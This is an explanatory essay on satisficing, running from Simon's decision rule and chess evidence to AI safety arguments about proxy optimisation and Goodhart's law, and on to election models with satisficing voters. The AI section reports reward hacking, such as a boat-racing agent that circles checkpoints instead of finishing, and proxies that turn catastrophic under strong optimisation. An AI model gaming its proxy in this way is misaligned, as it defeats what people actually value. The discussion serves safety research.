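# Satisficing as a limit on optimisation in AI agents, compared with satisficing voters

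## Satisficing, maximising and the danger of optimising too hard

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, developed the idea in two papers, from 1955 and 1956, to explain how people decide when they cannot examine every possibility. The opposite, maximising, means comparing the options and taking the one that scores highest. The contrast was first used in economics and psychology, and later in election modelling and AI safety. In some mathematical models of elections, voters are content with any party close enough to their own views. In AI safety, researchers have proposed good-enough rules to keep an artificial agent from pushing an imperfect goal to extremes.

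### Simon's rule

Economists of the 1950s mostly assumed a decision maker who knows the options, can compute what follows from each, and picks the best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) explains that this person must put a value on every possible outcome, rank all outcomes in one consistent order, and know which outcome each action will bring, or at least the probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. In chess, for example, sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon cut the number of lines to examine in two sample positions to fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly good moves.

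In Simon's alternative, options arrive one after another, and the decision maker stops searching at the first one that meets an aspiration level, or threshold, for what counts as good enough. This level changes with experience. Simon (1978) said in a Nobel lecture that aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall in harsher surroundings. This adjustment helps because a fixed standard can be so high that nothing ever passes, or so low that almost everything does. After failure, the level falls until something passes, and after easy success it rises until few options do. A persistent decision maker may also keep the level unchanged and widen the search.

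Simon's example was a house sale in which the owner regards $15,000 as acceptable. Suppose ten offers arrive in this order: $13,200, $11,900, $14,600, $15,800, $12,500, $17,100, $19,400, $14,000, $16,300 and $13,700. A satisficer with a fixed level of $15,000 sells at the fourth offer, for $15,800, and never hears the other six. A satisficer who starts at $18,000 and lowers the level by $500 after every refusal sells at the sixth, for $17,100. A maximiser who can choose from all ten offers takes $19,400.

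Real offers tend to lapse, which makes maximising more work. Suppose the seller knows that each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that a refused buyer does not come back. The seller can work backwards from the tenth offer, which is worth $15,000 on average, so the ninth is worth taking only above $15,000. With two offers still to come, the cut-off is $16,250, and by the same calculation it is about $18,500 for the first offer. Given the ten offers above, this seller also waits for the $19,400. In an appendix, Simon derived the general rule that the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the house stays unsold that day.

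A maximiser can use a threshold too, but it sets that threshold differently from a satisficer. The maximising seller computes it from a complete forecast of future offers, whereas Simon's seller starts high and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

Simon also answered the objection that, even if $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, any sensible person would rather have $25,000. He replied that the seller may never face both offers at once. He also argued that where each extra dollar matters less than the last, a scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, can be a fair approximation to the full scale.

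### Evidence that people satisfice

Someone who chooses less than the best option might be satisficing, or might be trying to maximise and making mistakes. Outside a laboratory the two are hard to tell apart, because a researcher rarely knows what each option was worth. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, study chess endgames with six or fewer pieces, which computers have solved, so anyone can look up whether a legal move wins, draws or loses under perfect play.

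In Salant and Spenkuch's model, a player who examines a move gets only a noisy estimate of its value, and the noise grows with the move's complexity. They measured complexity by the distance to checkmate and by the number of replies open to the opponent. In a separate experiment, nearly 4,000 online players judged moves less accurately as either measure rose.

If one of several winning moves in a position is made more complex, satisficing and maximising predict opposite changes in how often the other winning moves are played, which makes for an unusually clean test. A satisficer goes through the moves in some order and plays the first whose estimate clears the aspiration level. The more complex move fails that check more often, so the search continues and the other winning moves are played more often. A maximiser compares the estimates and plays the move with the highest. Complexity makes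 a move's estimate noisier, and a noisier estimate is more often the highest by luck, so the other winning moves are played less often.

Salant and Spenkuch ran it on about 227 million choices by some 237,000 experienced players in rated games on the website Lichess between 2013 and 2020. The other winning moves gained, including in positions with ten or fewer legal moves, in games with long time limits, and in positions where every winning move was complex. A preference for quick wins could have affected the result by making a distant checkmate less attractive as well as harder to see. So they also compared moves at the same distance from mate that left the opponent different numbers of replies, and the direction of the result did not change. They then tested each of the 61,337 players who had made at least 1,000 of the choices, and rejected maximisation for more than 80% of them at the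 5% significance level.

This is strong evidence about chess, but it transfers less easily to other choices. Players averaged under two seconds a move, although the result also held in slower games. More importantly, a chess player who stops at the first winning move gives up nothing, provided the move does win, whereas a house seller who stops at $15,800 may be giving up $3,600. We cannot tell from the chess data how readily people accept a loss of that kind.

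Whether satisficing is a weakness depends on the setting. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and found two traditions that had largely ignored each other. One studies risk, where the decision maker knows all the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and satisficing usually does worse than optimising. The other studies problems that are too large to compute or whose possible outcomes nobody can list beforehand, where a simple good-enough rule can beat far more elaborate methods.

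### Utility, proxies and Goodhart's law

So far, the satisficer has known what it wants but has had difficulty finding it. The case for satisficing in AI starts from a different difficulty, which takes a few terms to state.

Utility is a number that stands for how much an agent values an outcome. When an action may lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

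EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

where a is the action and s runs over the outcomes. An action with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 70% chance of one worth 20 has an expected utility of 44. From here on, a maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Mathematicians write the operation as "arg max", and Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat most optimisation as some variant of it.

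Maximising becomes dangerous when the numbers being maximised are wrong. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they give an AI system a proxy, a measurable goal that only partly matches what people want. A proxy may be a game score or the output of a second model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. The result tends to follow Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In a well-known case, an agent playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* was rewarded for reaching checkpoints along the course, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting them instead of finishing the race.

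An option's proxy score is its true value plus an error. An option can score well because it is good or because the error raises its score, and the highest-scoring options tend to have both advantages. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a choice rule favours options with high proxy scores. Mild pressure mostly removes bad options, whereas strong pressure selects only from the top of the list, where large errors are concentrated.

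*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a small numerical example. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn and collide. The agent assigns the same values to the first three outcomes but 1.0 to the collision. A maximiser would therefore crash the trains, even though its proxy is exactly right in three of the four cases.

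The damage also builds up gradually. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that starts from some spread of probability over the settings and multiplies the weight of each by e^(k × value), with k for the optimisation pressure. If all four settings start out equally likely, the rule gives these figures:

| Optimisation pressure k | Chance of a collision | Average value to the agent | Average value to people |
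|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The agent's own average climbs all the way down the table, so anyone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement.

Testing the proxy more strictly helps less than one might hope. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, a proxy can agree with them in every state but one and still be catastrophic, meaning that optimising it without limit drives the true value to its minimum. A world made up of ten two-way switches has 1,024 states, and agreement on 1,023 of them would not rule out catastrophe. The theorem establishes that such proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

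Other work examines when optimisation becomes harmful. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a formal result by Skalse and colleagues that optimising a proxy can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a high proxy score usually goes with real quality early in training, but later comes to depend on surface features that merely tend to accompany quality.

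Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw on mathematical work showing that the effect of optimising a proxy harder depends on how common extreme errors are relative to extreme true values. If extreme true values are more common, more optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the link between proxy and goal first fades to nothing and then reverses, so that optimising harder makes things worse. Maier and colleagues think the reversed case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. This is a judgement, because the proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions, and nobody can measure how the errors are distributed without being able to write down the true goal. Being unable to measure the errors also supports their practical point that developers cannot know in advance when more optimisation will start to do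 harm.

### Why a threshold looks like a remedy

If the harm occurs at the top of the proxy scale, an agent that stops before the top should avoid much of it. A satisficer has no reason to prefer a score of 1.0 to 0.9 when 0.6 is enough. Maier and colleagues call for a principled limit on optimisation, such as ending training early to leave a safety margin. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the better part of a trusted range of ordinary actions. In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) built aspiration levels into a small working model, which rejects every proposed action if each falls below a minimum on some goal.

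Simon's house seller settles for good enough because finding the best is too hard. A safety designer wants a machine to settle for good enough even when it could easily find the best, because the designer distrusts the measure of "best". The chess study and other evidence that satisficing serves people well when the best is hard to find do not settle whether it works when the measure itself is in doubt.

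In an election, a moderate outcome is one near the centre of the voters' positions, and for an AI agent it is one near ordinary behaviour. In either case, a claim that outcomes are moderate can be about the average or the worst case. Two of the classical decision rules that Simon set out in 1955 differ in the same way. One picks the action with the best expected value, and the other picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

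The railway junction example shows the difference between the two senses. Suppose the agent has an aspiration level of 0.6 on its own scale, examines the four settings in random order and takes the first that passes. Three settings pass: both trains going straight, only the second turning, and the collision. The average value to people is 0.53, compared with zero for the maximiser. But one run in three still ends in a collision, so the worst case is as bad as before. If the aspiration level is raised to 0.95, only the collision passes.

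A similar gap appears in elections, where two parties equally far to the left and right of the centre have a moderate average position though neither is moderate. In the election models, parties competing for satisficing voters meet at the centre if the voters are tolerant enough and otherwise settle apart. When the parties do meet, their moderation comes from competing for the votes of many people, each with their own threshold. A single machine has one threshold and often one chance to act, with no other choosers to offset a bad pick. It is unclear whether we can infer anything about such a machine from the moderation that many satisficing voters produce.

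## How satisficing voters move two competing parties

Mathematical models of elections usually place voters and parties along a single line from left to right. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, used a scale from 0 to 100, adapted from Harold Hotelling's earlier model of competing firms. The parties in this theory want only the rewards of office, so they choose the policies that will win the most votes. The voters are maximisers who support the party they expect to benefit them most, which is the party nearest to them on the line.

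Suppose everyone votes, and the parties start at 25 and 75. Voters to the left of 50 support the left-hand party and the rest support the right-hand one. If the left-hand party moves to 45, the midpoint between the parties moves to 60. The party gains everyone between 50 and 60 and loses nobody, because voters on the far left still have no nearer party. The right-hand party can do the same. The parties stop moving only when both are at the median, the position with half the voters on either side, because a party that moves away from it gives its rival a majority. Political scientists call this the median voter theorem.

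Downs thought extreme voters might stay at home if their party moved toward the centre. He still expected parties starting at 25 and 75 to meet at 50 if the electorate had a single peak in the middle, because each would gain more votes there than it lost at the extremes. If voters formed two peaks near the extremes, he expected the parties to move apart. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, counts more than a dozen assumptions behind the basic prediction that parties converge, and concludes that dropping almost any of them is likely to leave some distance between the parties.

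### A model with satisficing voters

Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress have moved far apart since the 1960s, while surveys still find most voters near the middle. In *Why are U.S. Parties So Polarized?*, Yang, Abrams and colleagues (2020) try to explain this with a model that keeps Downs's left-right line and vote-seeking parties but assumes that voters satisfice.

The voters' positions follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on zero. Every distance is in standard deviations of that curve, so about two-thirds of voters lie between −1 and 1.

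Each voter finds a given party either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The probability that a party satisfies a voter at distance d is

s(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where σ is the voters' tolerance. A party that matches a voter's views exactly is always satisfactory. At a distance of σ the probability is 61%, at 2σ it is 14%, and at 3σ it is about 1%. Yang and colleagues also call σ the party's inclusiveness, because a party may satisfy distant voters either because they are broad-minded or because the party itself contains a wide range of views.

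A voter who finds neither party satisfactory abstains, and a voter who finds only one satisfactory votes for it. A voter satisfied with both picks one at random, even if the other is much closer to the voter's own position. Simon's decision maker, who takes the first satisfactory option, would behave the same way if the parties came up in random order.

In an example with parties at −0.4 and 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.5, a voter at 0.5 is 0.1 away from the right-hand party and 0.9 away from the left-hand party. The right-hand party has a 98% chance of satisfying this voter, and the left-hand party has a 20% chance. The voter supports the right-hand party 88% of the time, supports the left-hand party 10% of the time, and abstains 2% of the time. A maximising voter would choose the right-hand party every time. A satisficing voter at 2, far to the right, abstains more than 99% of the time.

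In general, if s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities that each party satisfies voters at position x, the share of those voters who support party 1 is

p₁ = s₁(1 − s₂) + ½ s₁s₂.

The first term covers voters satisfied with party 1 alone, and the second adds half of those satisfied with both. The party's total vote V₁ is the sum of its support at each position, weighted by how many voters are there. This is the integral of ρ(x) × p₁(x) over the whole line, where ρ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x.

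Finally, the parties move. If μ₁ is the position of party 1, then

dμ₁/dt = k × ∂V₁/∂μ₁.

Each party moves in whichever direction increases its vote, and it moves faster when it has more to gain. The constant k sets the overall speed. Both parties move at the same time, and they stop where neither can gain votes by moving slightly.

### Why the centre stops being stable

The formula for p₁ simplifies to s₁ − ½ s₁s₂, so a party's vote is everyone who finds it satisfactory, minus half of those who find both parties satisfactory. More voters find a party satisfactory when it is at the centre, where voters are most numerous, and this pulls both parties inward. A party with no rival would stay at the centre however intolerant the voters were. But the number of voters who find both parties satisfactory is highest when the parties stand together, and having to split those voters pushes the parties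 apart.

Suppose the parties have drifted a little way from the centre, one to each side. From the equations that Yang and colleagues give for the parties' movement, the ratio of the outward push to the inward pull is

R = (σ² + 1)^(3/2) / (2σ² × √(σ² + 2)).

At a tolerance of 1, this ratio is 0.82, so the pull is stronger and the parties return to the centre. The ratio rises to 1.01 at a tolerance of 0.8 and to 1.86 at a tolerance of 0.5. The two forces balance at a tolerance of about 0.807, and below that the parties move apart.

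When a party moves outward, it gains voters on its outer side and loses voters on its inner side. The inner voters are more numerous, but many of them also find the rival satisfactory, so losing one may reduce the party's total by only half a vote. When tolerance is low, outer voters seldom accept the rival, so each one gained adds nearly a full vote, and the gains can outweigh the losses. When tolerance is high, outer voters accept the rival almost as often as inner voters do, so the party loses more votes than it gains because there are more inner voters.

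Yang and colleagues explain this by turnout. If voters are tolerant, few abstain and the parties compete for the middle much as in Downs's theory. If voters are less tolerant, many of those far from the centre abstain when both parties meet there. With both parties at the centre, about 24% of the electorate abstains at the critical tolerance, and 44% at a tolerance of 0.5.

Just below the critical tolerance, neither party gains by leaving the centre while its rival stays there. At a tolerance of 0.7, a party's vote falls from 35.17% to 35.11% of the electorate if it moves from 0 to 0.1 while its rival stays at 0. If the rival is at −0.1, the same move raises the party's vote from 35.30% to 35.42%. The parties could therefore in principle stay at the exact centre indefinitely, but any small disturbance makes it worthwhile for them to separate, and each move outward by one encourages the other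 to move outward too. Tolerance must fall below about 0.51 before a party gains by leaving the centre while its rival stays.

### How far apart the parties settle

For two parties with the same tolerance, Yang and colleagues derive an exact formula for the distance μ between each party and the centre:

μ² = σ² × [(σ² + 1) / (σ² + 2)] × ln[(σ² + 1)³ / (4σ⁴(σ² + 2))].

The quantity inside the logarithm is R², the square of the ratio of push to pull. If the pull is stronger, the logarithm is negative and no separated position exists. With a tolerance of 0.5, σ² is 0.25, so the part before the logarithm is 0.25 × 1.25 / 2.25, or 0.139. R² is 3.47, and its logarithm is 1.245. The product of 0.139 and 1.245 is 0.173, whose square root is 0.416. The parties therefore settle about 0.42 standard deviations to either side of the centre.

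The same formula gives the other positions in this table. Turnout follows from the vote integral, because everyone who finds at least one party satisfactory votes.

| Tolerance σ | Where the parties settle | Turnout if both stood at the centre | Turnout where they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.8 | ±0.09 | 76% | 76% |
| 0.7 | ±0.31 | 70% | 75% |
| 0.5 | ±0.42 | 56% | 67% |
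| 0.2 | ±0.30 | 25% | 36% |
| 0.1 | ±0.19 | 13% | 19% |

The gap opens quickly once tolerance drops below 0.807, but without a jump. (Yang and colleagues call the change a subcritical pitchfork bifurcation, a term mathematicians usually reserve for cases with a jump.) The average of the two parties' positions is zero in every row, but the winner's distance from the centre changes.

In this version of the model, the parties are furthest apart at a tolerance of about 0.47, when each stands 0.417 from the centre. Even then, both are more moderate than most voters, as 34% of voters are further right than the right-hand party and another 34% are further left than the left-hand one.

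At lower tolerances the parties move closer together again. Voters accept only parties very near them, so a small gap is enough to avoid sharing voters. At a tolerance of 0.2, 14% of the electorate would be satisfied with both parties if they took the same position, but only 1.4% is satisfied with both when they stand at ±0.30. Moving further out would barely reduce the number of voters a party shares and would take it away from the crowded middle. The parties are therefore nearer the centre at a tolerance of 0.2 than at 0.5, although 64% of voters find neither satisfactory at 0.2. Parties can stand close to the centre when voters accept almost any party, but also when voters are very hard to satisfy.

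Yang and colleagues also tried parties with unequal tolerances and a second policy dimension. The parties still settled at different positions over a wide range of tolerances, and in two dimensions they settled on opposite sides of a circle around the centre.

### Satisficing or abstention?

Yang and colleagues also put maximising voters into the same framework, and both parties returned to the centre. They conclude that satisficing is a key ingredient in the result. However, their maximising voters always vote, so the comparison changes both how voters choose between parties and whether they can abstain.

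In one version of an older model by Hinich and Ordeshook (1970), in *Plurality Maximization vs Vote Maximization*, people vote for the nearer candidate but abstain if that candidate is beyond a fixed distance. Suppose two vote-seeking candidates stand a little to either side of the centre. If one takes a small step inward, the halfway point between them moves only half as far, so that candidate gains half a step's worth of voters in the middle but loses a full step's worth at the outer edge of their support. The step gains votes overall only if voters at the outer edge are less than half as numerous as those in the middle.

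For a bell curve, the candidates therefore meet at the centre when the cut-off is above about 1.18 standard deviations. They move apart as it falls below that, then back toward the centre when it becomes very small. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern, although the voters here always choose the nearer candidate when they vote. This shows that abstention alone can separate vote-seeking candidates.

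Satisficing moves the parties further apart. Suppose every voter has the same fixed cut-off as before, but those with both parties in range now choose at random. A party that steps outward gains a full vote for each new voter at its outer edge and loses only half a vote for each one it leaves at its inner edge. These gains and losses balance when each party's distance from the centre is 0.35 divided by the cut-off, for any cut-off above about 0.6. With a cut-off of 1.5, the parties stand at ±0.23, whereas both would stand at the centre if voters chose the nearer party. With a cut-off of 1, they stand at ±0.35 instead of ±0.18.

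In this variant, the gap between the parties shrinks as tolerance grows but never closes. It closes in the 2020 model because Yang and colleagues assume that a voter judges the two parties independently, so the same voter may accept one party and reject another with an identical position. Tolerant voters bring the parties close together in both models, but the critical value of 0.807 depends on the independence assumption.

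### The test on Congress

Yang and colleagues tested their model on the voting records of the US Congress from 1861 to 2015. They used DW-NOMINATE, which scores legislators on a left-right scale, placing those who vote alike close together. A party's position was the average score of its members. Its tolerance was the standard deviation of those scores multiplied by a constant, because they reasoned that a party with varied members appeals to a wider range of voters.

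Yang and colleagues started the simulation with the parties' actual positions in 1861 and let the equations move them. They updated each party's tolerance from the data for every two-year Congress but kept the electorate fixed. They chose three constants to fit the record as closely as possible: 0.93 for the spread of the electorate, 3.73 for the conversion from legislators' spread to tolerance, and 2.54 for the pace of movement. The correlation between the predicted and actual gap was 0.75. The largest errors came around the two world wars and after the Republicans' recent move to the right. *An affinity based opinion dynamics model* (2025) adds that even an extended version fails to reproduce periods when American opinion moved in waves.

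Keeping the electorate fixed is a reasonable simplification. In the national election surveys that Yang and colleagues used, covering 1972 to 2012, the most common answer was always "moderate". In the Gallup polling report *U.S. Political Parties Historically Polarized Ideologically*, Brenan (2025) wrote that Americans' overall ideology held steady in 2024, while record shares of Republicans called themselves conservative and record shares of Democrats called themselves liberal. In *Is America really that polarized?*, Langfitt (2026) describes research that finds a "messy middle" majority with overlapping views, even though the country has become more polarised. Both reports are compatible with a broadly stable public and increasingly uniform parties.

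The correlation of 0.75 is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it appears. In the raw congressional data, the gap between the parties has a correlation of −0.77 with the spread of views inside them, so a straight line fitted to those data would track the gap about as well as the simulation does. The simulation takes the spread as an input, so much of its success comes from this existing relationship. The model gives a possible explanation for the relationship, but the fit does not rule out others. The 77 Congresses also provide less evidence than 77 independent observations would, since most legislators serve in several of them.

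Another explanation is party discipline. If leaders persuade their members to vote together, the members' scores bunch up and the two parties' scores move apart, even if voters have not changed. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a simpler score, based on how often each House member sided with each party's majority between 1941 and 2015. They found a correlation of −0.59, so the link does not depend on the details of DW-NOMINATE. But the simpler score also comes from legislators' votes, so party discipline could explain this correlation too.

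Yang and colleagues separately checked the mechanism against the election surveys, in which 55,674 people over 18 survey years rated their feelings toward liberals and conservatives from 0 to 100. They counted a rating of 50 or more as satisfied and placed the two groups at opposite ends of a seven-point scale. They then estimated voters' tolerance from how quickly satisfaction fell with the distance between a respondent's own position and the group's. Tolerance had a correlation of 0.51 with the spread of legislators' scores and −0.58 with the gap between the parties in Congress. This is the best support for the mechanism because it measures voters directly, but the correlations are based on only 18 survey years, and counting a neutral rating of 50 as satisfied is generous.

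The level of tolerance fitted to the survey is also a problem. For 2012, it was 3.3 points on the seven-point scale. Answers on such a scale cannot have a standard deviation above 3, so this tolerance is at least 1.1 standard deviations of the electorate, well above the critical 0.807. Taken literally, it would put both parties at the centre. Yang and colleagues used the survey only to check the direction of change, which it does reasonably well. The claim that American voters are below the critical tolerance depends on the fitted conversion constant. With the fitted values, the critical point corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.20 in the scores of a party's legislators, and a larger constant would lower that figure.

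The test shows that falling tolerance could have driven the parties apart without any change in the public's views, but not that it did. Grofman's review describes many departures from Downs's assumptions that produce separated parties, so the separation alone is weak evidence for any one of them.

### The parties are maximisers

Only the voters satisfice in this model. The parties have no aspiration level, so a party with 37% of the electorate will move slightly if that would bring it to 37.1%. In the terms used for AI agents, the parties put steady optimisation pressure on a measurable goal, the number of votes.

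When voters are tolerant, the parties meet at the centre because most voters are there and the parties compete as hard as they can for them. Maximising voters who always vote also bring both parties to the centre, so replacing them with satisficers either leaves the parties where they were or moves them apart.

The outcome also depends on what the parties maximise. In a supplement, Yang and colleagues consider parties that seek the largest share of the votes cast instead of the largest number. Two such parties meet at the centre. Voters who accept both parties split evenly between them, so each party loses the same number of votes to the other. The only remaining incentive is to move toward the middle, where more of the voters are. Yang and colleagues found that adding even a very small third party makes the two large ones separate again.

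For American elections, vote share is arguably the better goal. Hinich and Ordeshook point out that Downs thought candidates in single-member districts, such as those of the House of Representatives, should maximise their lead over the rival, and that maximising total votes suits proportional systems with many parties. A candidate can win with 40,000 votes against 30,000 and lose with 50,000 against 60,000. The explanation for Congress therefore relies either on parties that care about total votes for some other reason or on the threat from minor parties. Wolf and Meir (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*. In their model, people vote only if the difference between the candidates is worth the effort, and only competition for the margin of victory draws the candidates together.

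## What changes the result: other electorates and parties that satisfice

The critical tolerance of 0.807 applies to an electorate whose positions follow a bell curve and to one formula for how satisfaction falls with distance. Machado and Venegeroles (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking, Hysteresis, and Convergence to the Mean Voter*, let both vary and keep the rest of Yang and colleagues' model.

### Other satisfaction curves

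In this general version, a party at distance d satisfies a voter with probability f(d/σ), where σ is again the tolerance. A party that matches the voter's views always satisfies, and the probability falls steadily towards zero as the distance grows. The curve must also be smooth and rounded at the top, so that a very small distance costs a party almost nothing. For a symmetric electorate, the critical tolerance is the value of σ that solves

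∫ [f″(t)(1 − ½f(t)) + ½f′(t)²] ρ(σt) dt = 0,

where t is distance in units of tolerance and runs from zero to infinity, f′ and f″ are the slope and curvature of the satisfaction curve, and ρ is the height of the electorate at each position.

Suppose both parties stand at the centre. The first part of the bracket measures a party's gain from a small step outward while its rival stays put. The second part adds the gain from the rival stepping the other way, which leaves fewer voters to share. If the integral is positive, the parties move apart.

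When tolerance is very low, each party appeals only to a narrow band of voters, who are spread almost evenly across that band. This makes the integral positive for any satisfaction curve of this kind. When tolerance is very high, every voter is near the top of the curve, where the curvature is negative, so the integral is negative. The integral must therefore cross zero in between, so every symmetric electorate with some voters at its centre has a critical tolerance.

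Machado and Venegeroles recover a critical tolerance of 0.807 for the original model. They also try the Cauchy curve, f(t) = 1/(1 + t²), under which a party satisfies 10% of voters three tolerances away instead of 1%. With a bell-curve electorate, the critical tolerance rises to 0.975. Most of this difference comes from how the two formulas define tolerance. If tolerance is measured as the distance at which a party satisfies half the voters, the critical values are 0.95 standard deviations for the original model and 0.98 for the Cauchy curve.

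The rounded top of the satisfaction curve matters more, because the proof does not cover the earlier variant with a fixed cut-off, where the curve has a flat top and the gap between the parties never closes.

The change at the critical tolerance is a supercritical pitchfork bifurcation, as Machado and Venegeroles call it, because the outer positions are stable and emerge gradually from the centre. Yang and colleagues mislabelled it "subcritical".

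### The mean voter and lopsided electorates

The median and mean of voters' positions coincide in a symmetric electorate but differ in a lopsided one, and Machado and Venegeroles prove that very tolerant voters draw both parties to the mean. If five voters are at 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, the median is 1 and the mean is 2. Parties in Downs's model would meet at 1, while parties facing very tolerant satisficers would meet near 2, even though three of the five voters would prefer 1.

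This happens because, near the top of the satisfaction curve, the probability of satisfying a voter falls roughly with the square of the voter's distance from the party. A party that maximises its vote therefore takes the mean position, which minimises the average squared distance to the voters. A step towards the voter at 7 raises that voter's chance of being satisfied by more than it lowers the chance of a voter close by. In Downs's model, by contrast, distance matters only in determining which party is nearer to a voter. High tolerance thus leads the parties to agree, but on a position that a small and distant minority can shift.

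Below the critical tolerance, the parties in a lopsided electorate settle at unequal distances from the position they used to share. Machado and Venegeroles also argue that this polarisation can outlast its cause, because the parties' positions depend on past as well as current tolerance, an effect known as hysteresis. As tolerance falls, the parties stay together for a while after their shared position becomes unstable, then separate. When tolerance rises again, they remain apart at levels where they were still together during the fall.

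In their example, 36% of the voters form a compact group around −1 and 64% form a looser group around 1.2. The mean is 0.40 and the median about 0.25. The example supports a weaker claim than lasting polarisation. For this electorate, the equations give a critical tolerance of about 1.5 and have no separated solution just above it. The parties therefore reunite at the same tolerance at which their shared position became unstable, and the two paths differ because the parties left that position late. The delay depends on how long they can stay at an unstable position, and any small disturbance would shorten it. The general theorem covers only what happens close to the critical tolerance, so it does not settle whether other electorates would keep the parties apart for longer.

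### Parties made up of many members

So far each party has been a single point. *Modeling of Political Systems using Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Lanzetti, Hajar and Dörfler, 2022) instead treats each party as a distribution of members. Each member moves in the direction that would win more votes, on average, against the rival party's members.

If tolerance is below 0.807 and members start close enough to the two separated positions, all of each party's members converge on that party's position. Above the critical tolerance, members who start near the centre all converge on the centre. Lanzetti and colleagues prove these results only for parties that start near these positions, and a few members far from the rest are enough to exclude a party from the theorem.

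Real parties never become this uniform, partly because their members answer to different districts. The result is still relevant to the evidence from Congress, because Yang and colleagues had to take the spread of views inside each party from the data. In the model of Lanzetti and colleagues, competing for votes reduces that spread. If a narrower party also appeals to a narrower range of voters, as Yang and colleagues assumed, the two effects would reinforce each other, with competition making each party more uniform and that uniformity pushing the parties apart.

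### Abstention without satisficing, and satisficing without abstention

Hinich and Ordeshook's older model showed that abstention can separate parties whose voters do not satisfice. A small change to the satisficing model provides the opposite test. Suppose voting is compulsory, and voters who find neither party satisfactory toss a coin. Party 1 then gains half of those voters, and its support at any position becomes

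p₁ = s₁ − ½s₁s₂ + ½(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) = ½ + ½(s₁ − s₂).

The term that multiplied s₁ by s₂ is gone, so the rival's position no longer affects where party 1 does best. Each party does best at the position that satisfies the most voters. With a bell curve, that is the centre at every level of tolerance, even for voters with a fixed cut-off. Satisficing alone therefore does not separate the parties in a bell-curve electorate, but it widens the gap between them once dissatisfied voters can stay at home.

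Parties that maximise their lead instead of their total vote also go to the centre, because the lead depends on s₁ − s₂ whether or not anyone abstains.

Voters can leave a party by voting for a third party as well as by abstaining. *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem* (Jones, Sirianni and Fu, 2021) combines three departures from Downs: voters who stay at home when the two main candidates seem much alike to them, third parties fixed at the two ends of the scale, and an electorate with two peaks. Voters in this model choose among the two main candidates, a third party and abstention with probabilities that depend on how attractive each option is, rather than satisficing.

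With candidates at 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the settings Jones and colleagues use most, a voter at 0.5 supports each candidate 30% of the time, abstains 36% of the time and otherwise votes for a third party. A voter at 0.9 supports the nearer candidate 44% of the time and a third party 20% of the time. The candidates meet at the median, settle between the two groups' peaks, or settle further out than the peaks, depending on how far apart the groups of voters are and how widely each is spread.

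Those simulations add indifference and third parties together, so they cannot show how much each contributes. An appendix isolates the effect of third parties by having everyone vote for the nearest of four options: the two candidates and third parties at 0 and 1. If both candidates start at 0.5 and one moves left, its boundaries with the left-hand third party (initially at 0.25) and with its rival (initially at 0.5) both shift left by half that distance. The candidate who moves gains votes overall only if there are more voters around 0.25 than around 0.5.

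If the electorate has a single central peak, the candidates stay together. If it consists of two equal groups, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the candidates start to separate when the groups' centres are about 0.31 apart. Beyond about 0.39, the candidates become more extreme than the groups they appeal to. In this version, third parties can separate the candidates even with full turnout and no satisficing, but only when the electorate is already divided.

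Jones and colleagues also apply the full model to two sets of American data. For a 2017 political survey with a median of 0.42, the candidates settle at about 0.25 and 0.51. For a sample of Twitter users with a median of 0.57, they settle at about 0.20 and 0.65. Jones and colleagues chose behavioural settings for the voters that seemed plausible and did not fit them to election results, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not test it.

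### When the parties satisfice

In *Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2005), the parties satisfice instead of the voters. The voters maximise, in that everyone votes and always chooses the platform they prefer. The parties' aspiration level is winning, so a party that wins keeps its platform for the next election, while a party that loses may look for another.

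Suppose there are eleven possible platforms, at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the median voter is at 52. If voters prefer closer platforms, the one nearer to 52 wins every contest. An incumbent at 80 loses to a challenger at 30, and the winning platform then moves to 70, 40, 60 and finally 50. No other platform beats 50, so the party that finds it keeps it and stays in office. Neither party needs to know where the median voter is. If losers pick platforms at random, they have a one in eleven chance of landing on 50 at each election, so the search takes eleven elections on average.

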